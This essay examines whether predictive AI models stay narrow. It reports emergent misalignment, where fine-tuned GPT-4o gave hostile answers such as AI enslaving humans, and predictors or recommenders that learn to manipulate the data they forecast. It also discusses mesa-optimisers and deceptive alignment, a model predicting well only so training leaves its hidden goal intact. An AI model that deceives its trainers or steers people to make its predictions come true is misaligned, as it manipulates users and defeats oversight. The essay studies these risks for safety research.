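Whether a model can stay narrow as it improves depends on how much information from outside its subject would improve its predictions. If a forecaster already has the temperature, wind and pressure, knowing what people are saying about the weather would barely improve a forecast of tomorrow's rain. A weather service trying to reduce its errors therefore has little reason to train its model on newspapers.

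A company's model for forecasting electricity demand might start with the temperature and the time of day. Adding public holidays would reduce its errors, and so would adding television schedules, factory orders and, eventually, what people post online about their evening plans. Each addition makes sense by itself, but after enough of them the model is learning how people make decisions.

Markets are harder still, because the price of a share tomorrow depends on what traders believe today, including about one another and about published forecasts. A model that outputs only a price could lower its errors by representing these beliefs. Predicting what a website's users will do raises the same difficulty, and a recommender system may also shift the tastes it is supposed to predict. Text is the extreme case, because people write about everything, and predicting the next word of an argument requires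 some representation of what the writer is trying to achieve.

A market model lacks the protection that the chess network had, which was that no possible output could be an action against a person. This doesn't make the market model an agent, but its safety has to depend on its reward and on what people do with its outputs, as it does for Bengio's much broader predictor.

### Why fine-tuning a general model does not make it narrow

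Companies often make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on a small dataset for one task. In early 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues showed that such a model can be less narrow than it looks to its users.

Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, with no mention of the flaw. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The rate of harmful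 or hostile answers was 5.9% on a larger set of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when the training text presented insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure. The amount of data also mattered. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports little misalignment after training on 500 different examples and a great deal after 6,000.

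Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in every field led to broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced the effect, although a reward carries far less information than a written example.

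Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the model, and found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona", which is strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, the model learned about such characters in pretraining, when it learned to imitate human text, and fine-tuning made one of them more prominent. After they trained the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples, the misalignment disappeared.

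*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes parts of this explanation. The paper used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The more similar the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between a question's distance from the fine-tuning data and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Putting the same content into a different format, such as rewriting medical advice as code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The paper concludes that bad behaviour spreads from the training data in a predictable way, and rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil character.

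The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions from the field of the training data. They score the change as a fraction of the worst possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 10% of answers to 55% scores 0.5. Models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size, whereas Betley's group had found less misalignment in smaller OpenAI models. The model with the highest score had also lost some of its general ability, which can look like misbehaviour, and the one with the lowest may have scored low only because the fine-tuning method had little effect on it. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

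In that study, eight models trained on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The same models gave more discriminatory answers after the training, a change that a developer who relied on the original questions would have missed.

Bad advice has a stronger effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, up from less than 5%. Training on safe advice may be a less reliable remedy than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers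 made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

Mixing in other data works better than varying the pace of training when a developer wants to teach a model a narrow task and leave its other behavior alone. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the pace and found no run that learned the task as well as the others but behaved clearly better elsewhere. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used ordinary conversation for half of each fine-tuning dataset, and only one of its six models then showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

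These experiments are better evidence about narrowness than about agency. The fine-tuned models give hostile answers only some of the time, and Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, describes them as not coherent, so they don't behave like a system that keeps pursuing one outcome. Training them on a single task in the last stage did not make them narrow, because their outputs and knowledge stayed as broad as before. If ECMWF trained AIFS on falsified rainfall, its rain forecasts would get worse, and perhaps its cloud forecasts too, but it could not start recommending crimes, because it can only output weather forecasts.

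### Misuse without any agency

A narrow model can help a person with a bad goal even if the model has no goal of its own. A program that gives each possible next DNA letter a probability can also write DNA by repeatedly drawing a letter according to those probabilities and adding it to the sequence. In an interview published by Stanford (2025), one of Evo 2's developers said that a user who wants a new gene can supply the beginning and the model will continue it, much as ChatGPT completes a sentence.

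Better prediction makes this more useful. Suppose a laboratory wants an enzyme that breaks down plastic. If one in 10,000 sequences from an early model works, and one in 100 from a later model does, the laboratory needs about a hundredth as many tests with the later model. The accuracy that made the model worth building would reduce testing just as much for a group trying to make something harmful.

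Users can also direct the output towards a target, as the move-picking rule does in chess. Brixi and colleagues combined Evo 2 with other models that predict how accessible each part of the DNA is inside a cell, and searched for sequences that would produce a chosen pattern. Laboratory tests confirmed the designs. The combined system steered towards the chosen pattern, although the predictor itself didn't favour any. A model like AlphaGenome, which scores DNA but doesn't write it, could evaluate the candidates in a similar search.

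Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by narrowing its training data. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and kept viruses that infect only bacteria. ScienceBlog reports that the model therefore does poorly on the excluded viruses, no better than chance on some tasks, and that its output was "effectively random" when testers tried to make it produce those viruses' proteins. The developers consider the exclusion a precaution that will need continued work as such models become more capable.

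One reason is that the developers have made the model's parameters and training code public. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that if people can keep training a model after its release, nothing stops them from undoing much of its alignment. She was talking about language models, but further training can also add back knowledge that a genome model's developers left out. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least refuse requests and watch for suspicious ones, but this restriction makes independent research harder.

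Some of the remaining protection lies outside the model. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* points out that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is still slow and expensive. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what their customers are asking for. These barriers don't depend on what a model has learned. Leaving out training data, by contrast, has a drawback even when it works, because a model that performs at chance on human viruses is of little use to people designing vaccines against them.

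## Whether reducing prediction error rewards changing the world

A forecast about people can change what they do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that predicts which articles users will click. The system can lower its error by predicting its users better or by driving away those whose tastes are hard to predict. If training rewarded the second method, a system scored only on accuracy could become better at influencing people as it improved.

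### Forecasts that change their own targets

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize the problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Most forecasts that people pay for have such effects, but a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, is therefore too broad in claiming that these effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people.

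Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on data from the world that it would create. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on data from the world that the first one creates.

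Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that after a forecast of p, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p. A forecaster who starts at 50% sees 70% heads and changes the forecast to 70%. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, so the next forecast is 74%. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75% and stays there, because a forecast of 75% produces 75% heads.

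A forecast of 83% is wrong, because it raises the true frequency only to about 77%, but it lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Exaggerating adds a little error, and making the coin less random removes more. Choosing whichever forecast had the lowest error after publication would lead to this forecast, but retraining on past results doesn't.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can perform poorly when feedback is stronger. In one of its examples, methods for finding a stable point end at the model with the highest performative risk.

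### A forecast that causes a bank run

The coin has only one self-fulfilling forecast, meaning one that is accurate once published, but other situations have several. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run this month. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors ignore it, and the probability of a run is 30%. If it is 50% or higher, they hurry to withdraw their money, and the probability is 98%. Forecasts of 30% and 98% would therefore both be self-fulfilling.

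The log loss treats them very differently. An accurate forecast of p has an expected loss of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected log loss is about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.10 for a forecast of 0.98. The second loss is smaller because the event is then nearly certain. If the newspaper tried both forecasts and kept the one with the lower loss, it would keep the one that causes the run.

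Training on a fixed archive doesn't involve that comparison. If 30% of the banks in the archive suffered runs, the new model's predictions can't change that, and forecasting a 0.98 chance of a run for every bank scores very badly.

| Forecast | Loss on the archive | Chance of a run after publication | Loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 30% | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 2.74 | 98% | 0.10 |

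The archive may include earlier forecasts and the panics that followed, so a model could learn that alarming forecasts cause runs. This would help it answer questions about the effects of publishing a forecast. But causing a run would not lower any model's loss, because all the runs in the archive have already happened.

Checking the published forecasts against events wouldn't reveal the problem, since 98% of the banks with a forecast of 0.98 would suffer runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape their data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. The forecast that ruins the bank meets this standard, so accuracy after publication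 isn't enough for safety.

### What proper scoring rules fail to guarantee

Developers may not be able to solve the problem by choosing a better scoring rule. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, as they do under log loss. The usual proofs that a rule is proper assume that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

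*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that can influence the events they predict. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster would believe after publishing it, so an honest forecast is a self-fulfilling one. The paper shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

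In their own bank-run example, depositors respond more smoothly to the forecast than the newspaper's depositors do, and there are three self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the log loss, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss. A forecast of about 0.97 has the lowest expected loss, but it would make the true probability about 0.94. The log loss therefore rewards the forecaster both for making a run likely and for exaggerating its probability.

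The size of the exaggeration depends on how much influence the forecast has. In the coin example, each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound for yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, which at this level of influence limits the best-scoring forecast's error to 10 points. The coin forecast of 83% is wrong by about 7 points.

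They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear effects. In the 948 completed runs, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's five probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. The simulations provide little evidence about how strongly real forecasts influence events, but they suggest that where there is influence, the resulting errors won't always be negligible.

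For yes-or-no questions, developers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. But such a rule makes accuracy enormously more important for some probabilities than for others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A model trained this way might hardly learn to distinguish probabilities near one-half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

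Even where the special rules work, they favour either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling value, so a nearly honest forecaster could still have an incentive to cause the run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes, in a model that includes audits of the forecasts.

These theorems describe a forecaster that already takes the effects of its forecasts into account when maximising its score. They don't show which kinds of training would produce one.

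### When training finds the shortcut

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with tasks so simple that a program could easily learn to influence what it predicts if its training rewarded doing so. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step. The program can thus accept a larger error now to make smaller errors later.

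Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a program a little at a time to reduce its current error. Programs trained this way almost never learned the shortcut. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Copies that happened to predict high numbers made their own later predictions easier, so they were more likely to survive. Many populations, especially large ones, learned the shortcut, although the loss had not changed.

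In another task, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its immediate reward by half a point but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, which should have led the program to defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed too, even without selection between copies. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the round before. Its estimates wrongly credited that benefit to the current action. A learning algorithm set to ignore future rewards can therefore still learn behavior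 that increases them.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by moving each copy to a different environment after every step, so that if one copy made its environment more predictable, another copy would benefit. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tasks, though with ten copies and very frequent selection the program still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

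The same remedy failed in a simulated news service, where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. With it, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Most simulations ended with a single type of user.

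Some of this change was inevitable, because the researchers had built it into the simulation. To isolate the effect of selection, they compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, but less among those below that level. This is weak evidence that better predictors could be more prone to the problem.

The experiment used a one-layer network as the recommender and simulated the readers, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real news site. But a company that tries several recommenders on live users and keeps the one with the best results is doing a slower version of population-based training. Bengio's rule of consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of selection.

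### Whether a predictor has to know about itself

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" presents the dispute through people discussing a powerful prediction machine. An engineer denies that the machine could choose an answer because of the effects that answer would have. The engineer thinks the answer is just the event the machine expects, so the probability of the event given the answer is the probability of the event given itself, which is always 1.

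John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, defended a similar conclusion. He expected the machine to represent itself, if at all, as another object that makes accurate predictions. It would not have its answer until it had finished computing it, so it couldn't use the answer's effects to choose it. One commenter replied that training favours simple models. A model that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself is simpler than one that stores the information twice, so self-knowledge might add little complexity.

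Another commenter argued that the machine's self-knowledge matters less than where its score comes from. If its predictions affect the data that later determine its loss, training will favour a model that makes self-fulfilling predictions. The commenter agreed that a model probably wouldn't behave this way if developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then stopped changing it. I think this is the most useful distinction in the discussion, and Krueger's experiments support it, since very simple programs learned to change their data without a sophisticated picture of themselves.

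Demski pointed out that a self-fulfilling pattern could also develop without any search for one. Suppose someone keeps asking the machine what they will do next and often follows the prediction. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make their behaviour more regular still. A good enough predictor might anticipate the end point of this process and predict it immediately.

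A mistaken belief could have a similar effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell's follow-up, considers a machine with only a rough outside view of itself. In a commenter's example, the machine believes that the metal box on the desk always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. When its owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive, the machine works out what such a box would say. It gives a low probability, so the owner prints everything out, and the digital records are neglected and lost. The answer turned out to be correct, so checking it against events would not correct the belief. But the example doesn't explain how the machine acquired that belief, and a low loss on past data is no reason to expect it.

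### Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the reward for influencing people even if an oracle, the kind of confined question-answering AI that Karnofsky contrasted with tools, is a highly intelligent agent that wants to escape. Whenever their "counterfactual oracle" gives an answer, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before they read the answer. The reward is

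R = I × S

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. An answer can earn a reward only if nobody reads it, so the oracle gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates its readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden. Asked about the newspaper's bank, it would answer 0.3.

That answer happens to be correct after publication too, but this isn't always so. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would earn 10 without a published prediction, the network learns to predict 10. Publishing that prediction raises the profit to 13, and only a prediction of 17.5 would come true. In the experiment, the network's error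 fell to zero only on answers that stayed hidden.

Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction can be an advantage when the goal is to warn people. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An oracle could predict how many people a flood would kill if nobody read the forecast, which would show a town how many deaths an evacuation could prevent.

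The method also needs many questions, because if one answer in 100 is hidden, the oracle learns from only one question in 100. The operators must still find out what happened in those cases. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they would have to test it during an erasure, without having seen the oracle's advice. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict the effects of the second's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Nobody has to hide real answers, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

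Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that must choose from a short list of harmless answers. This limits what it can say to its operators, but its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. If the oracle picks one company from a list of shares likely to rise, investors may buy those shares and make the answer true. They warn against questions where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely. "Will there be a run on this bank?" could be such a question.

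### Predicting the effects of publication

Another approach separates the choice of a forecast from its effect on events. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that improve the forecast while holding the outcome's probability fixed, then update the probability and repeat. Retraining on each new set of results works this way. Such a procedure doesn't search for the forecast with the lowest loss, and when it settles, it settles on an honest one. They also find that prediction markets come close to honest forecasts when each trader has little influence.

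But the forecast the procedure settles on depends on its first forecast. In the bank-run example, a first forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. An unlucky first forecast can therefore produce a run even though the predictor has no incentive to choose that outcome.

Bengio and colleagues instead have their predictor treat publication as an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes to the world from outside. For each candidate value q, the surrounding program asks the predictor how likely a run would be if it published q. A forecast is consistent if

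q = Q(run | do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. The mark matters because ordinary conditional probabilities mix up causes and evidence. If a predictor merely learned that somebody had published a forecast of 0.98, it might infer that the bank was already in trouble. Under "do", the forecast can change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

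Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor this distinction by creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the training data. Training must not send any signal back through the published forecast.

For the newspaper's bank, the program would find that 0.3 and 0.98 are both consistent. Its rule could then be to choose the value that leads to less harm. If the rule were instead to choose the value with the lower expected loss, the program would pick 0.98 and the original problem would return.

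Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose a forecast of at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam persuades enough drivers to stay away to cut the true chance to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 80%. Bengio and colleagues would let the program publish the forecast closest to the true chance that results from it. In this example, that is just under 50%, about 30 points below the true chance of 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one consistent forecast always exists if the true probabilities change continuously with the forecast. Real crowds may respond too abruptly for this to help much.

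Writing the rules is easy for a bank run, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is much harder for an election in which a forecast of 40% for a candidate discourages donors, a forecast of 60% encourages them, and either would prove accurate. Publishing either forecast would influence the election, and withholding the forecast could too. Explicit rules make this choice visible, but somebody still has to make it. The rules also work only if the predictor is right about how people will react, and it may have few past reactions to learn from when the forecast is of a new kind.

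### Language models trained on text they influenced

Language models influence what people write, and developers train later models on some of that writing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes the general form of this cycle, performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the world and the changed world supplies the data for retraining. Jan Kulveit and colleagues asked in 2023 whether language models could close such a loop.

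A model's effects can easily end up in its successor's training data. Suppose a coding assistant recommends one software library more often than programmers used to choose it. More of next year's code will use that library, and a model trained on that code will recommend it more often. Like the coin forecaster, the models might settle at a stable point that nobody chose, which could mean worse software or less varied writing.

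A pretraining run doesn't reward a model for influencing what people will write next year. The text is fixed during the run, so that influence can't lower the model's loss.

Developers could reward influence on the world when they choose between models or training methods. Suppose a company keeps whichever method produces the lowest loss on newly collected text. If an earlier model built with that method made the text more predictable, the company would be rewarding that model's influence. Competitors train on much of the same public text, so they would share the benefit. This sharing resembles Krueger's remedy of moving copies between environments, which worked in the simple tasks but failed in the news simulation.

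The protection is weaker when a company trains on its own users' conversations, because its models shaped those conversations and competitors can't train on them. A model's successors may also have an advantage on public text if they are unusually good at predicting text that the model wrote. Developers could avoid both problems by comparing methods only on text from before their models' release, but that would make it harder to tell which method best predicts text about new events and text written in new ways.

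None of the experiments by Krueger, Oesterheld or Armstrong and their coauthors used a language model, so they don't show how strong this incentive is in practice. The incentive is probably weaker than the one from reinforcement learning on users' ratings, which rewards a model directly for its effect on people rather than through the text they write later.

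## Whether a predictor could contain an optimiser with its own goal

Training on a fixed archive removes the reward for influencing events, but it doesn't determine how a model arrives at its predictions. A model could produce good outputs by searching for them, and a search needs a standard for telling good candidates from bad ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a model that searches, and whether the model's standard would match the one its developers used.

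### Bottle caps and red doors

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because a human designer did the searching. Many trained networks are like the bottle cap. Gradient descent searched for settings with low loss, and the finished network just applies the rules those settings encode.

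Gradient descent could also reach settings that make the network run its own search. The network would then be an inner optimiser, or "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms. Nobody writes down its objective. Training keeps whatever objective led to good results on the training data, and several may have done equally well.

The paper's example is an agent trained to find the door in a series of mazes. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" always earn the same reward. If developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate expertly to the furniture. It is still skilled at navigating mazes but has the wrong objective, even though the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

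A similar mismatch in a predictor might be harmless. Suppose a language model searched for the most grammatical continuation of each text. It would predict edited books well and text messages badly, but it would still choose continuations for their grammar, without regard to what happens in the world. A mismatched objective is worrying only if it is also about the world.

### What makes a learned search more likely

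Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour search, and illustrated the point with a simple formula. Let P be the total amount of optimisation that training can do, and N the number of different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. If the model does an amount x of searching in each situation, and training must spend f(x) to build that ability, each situation receives

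(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training can do P = 1,000 units of optimisation in total, and giving the model x units of search uses f(x) = x² of them. With 10 situations, a model that only follows learned rules gets 100 units in each, and the best amount of search, x = 5, raises this only to 102.5. With 100 situations, the rules alone give 10 units in each, while using all the training on the ability to search gives about 32. Search helps more with 100 situations because training has to divide its work on rules among all of them, while the model can apply its whole search to the one it faces.

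Pressure towards simple solutions could also favour search, because a program that finds a way through any maze may be shorter than the list of turns that solves one long maze. Data about people could favour search too. Predicting people who pursue goals may require some representation of how they choose actions to achieve those goals, and a model might reuse that representation for its own search. A limit on computing time favours stored rules instead, since they are faster to apply.

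A language model meets the conditions of having varied tasks and people to predict, whereas a weather model has no people to predict. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests restricting each system's tasks, for instance by building many separate AI services, as Drexler proposed. Even if a search algorithm would be useful, gradient descent might have trouble finding it, because half of the algorithm may be no better than none.

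"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested in 2019 that an ordinary network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues later built a chess predictor that reached grandmaster level without built-in search. Its rating doesn't show whether it had learned to look ahead or had only learned many patterns, so researchers have to examine the internals of such networks to find out.

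### Searching for a rhyme and having a goal

A model can use search to make predictions without pursuing a goal of its own. For example, it can better predict the second line of a couplet by working out which rhymes the poet might be aiming for. The poem determines the objective of that search, and a different input, such as a recipe, would lead to a different one.

If a model had a goal about the world that lasted across inputs, such as making more paperclips, it would choose its continuations of a poem, a recipe and a court ruling for their effect on the number of paperclips, at least when they could affect it. The model wouldn't need any memory of earlier conversations, because its weights could encode the same goal each time.

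### Planning inside networks

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme in advance (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and traced its internal activity as it wrote the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The model had therefore picked a target word and chosen the earlier words to suit it. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it could easily miss other kinds of planning.

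Pretraining can teach a model to prepare for later words, even though it scores one token at a time. Predicting a later word draws on calculations the model made at earlier words, so the loss on the later word adjusts those calculations too. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine compared models trained with and without this influence. On an artificial task, ordinary training clearly taught the model to calculate in advance what only later positions needed. On ordinary text, most of the early calculations seemed useful for predicting the next word, though preparation for later words increased with model size.

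Newer studies find that planning varies with the model and the task. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the poetry task on which Claude had planned, and it improvised instead. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The base model already did some planning, and further training to follow instructions refined that planning. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), compared Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones could represent a coming word such as "accountant", which led them to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

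Networks that play games look further ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program. In a selected set of positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares involved made the network's current move worse. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning. They found internal plans for where to push the boxes, and changing those plans changed what the network did.

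The clearest example of an inner objective comes from a much simpler setting. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule. For a one-number version, suppose the sequence is 2, 6, 18 and each number is w times the one before. A program could start from w = 0 and adjust it to reduce the squared error

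(6 − 2w)² + (18 − 6w)²

One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/80 gives w = 3, so the program predicts 54. Von Oswald's group found that their networks had learned to do something similar for each new sequence, although nobody had programmed them to. By the 2019 definition, these networks contain optimisers. But their objective is to fit the numbers in the current sequence, which helps the networks predict, and it lasts only as long as that sequence.

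These studies show that networks can learn to search and to choose present outputs for the sake of later ones, which removes one reason to think inner optimisers are impossible. None of them found a goal about the world that a model kept from one input to the next, or showed that networks that search tend to develop one. They don't rule out such goals in large predictors either, because the researchers were looking for rhymes, game moves and rules fitted to data, not lasting goals.

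### Whether prediction is an easy goal to learn

With so little direct evidence, much of the argument is about the kinds of model that training is likely to favour. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that preventing a model from having its own goal is easier for predictors than in any other case they know of, though still not easy. They most want to avoid deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other long-term goal predicts well during training only so that training will not change its goal.

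Their main argument is that prediction is a simple goal. Any model needs detailed knowledge of the world to predict well, whatever its goal. Once it has this knowledge, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra information to specify, much less than "satisfy human preferences", because preferences are complicated. Training that favours simple models might therefore replace a complicated goal with a simpler one that leads to the same behaviour for a while, but replacing the goal of prediction would barely simplify the model.

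The model must also represent how the world becomes its data. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the "camera". For a language model, it includes the writing of web pages and the collection and filtering of their text. Models with different representations of the camera can fit the training data equally well but make different predictions later. One model might predict what would appear on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, while another might estimate which data stream, real or simulated, its input comes from.

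A deceptive model wouldn't need to store an idea of the camera, since it could work out at any moment which prediction would serve its goal. But it would need a way to recognise that goal, such as a count of paperclips. The outcome then depends on whether the deceptive or the honest model has the shorter specification, and nobody has measured this for a real model. The 2023 paper suggests making data collection as simple as possible, which would at least shorten the honest model's specification.

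A deceptive model would also need to know that it is being trained and to care about the future. Pretraining gives a model little reason to learn that it is in training, and doesn't directly reward it for achieving anything later. Neither obstacle is permanent, because knowing how developers filter text can improve a model's predictions, and so can predicting people's long-term plans. Gradient descent might then reuse the machinery that predicts those plans for the model's own planning, which the authors consider more likely when developers add reinforcement learning.

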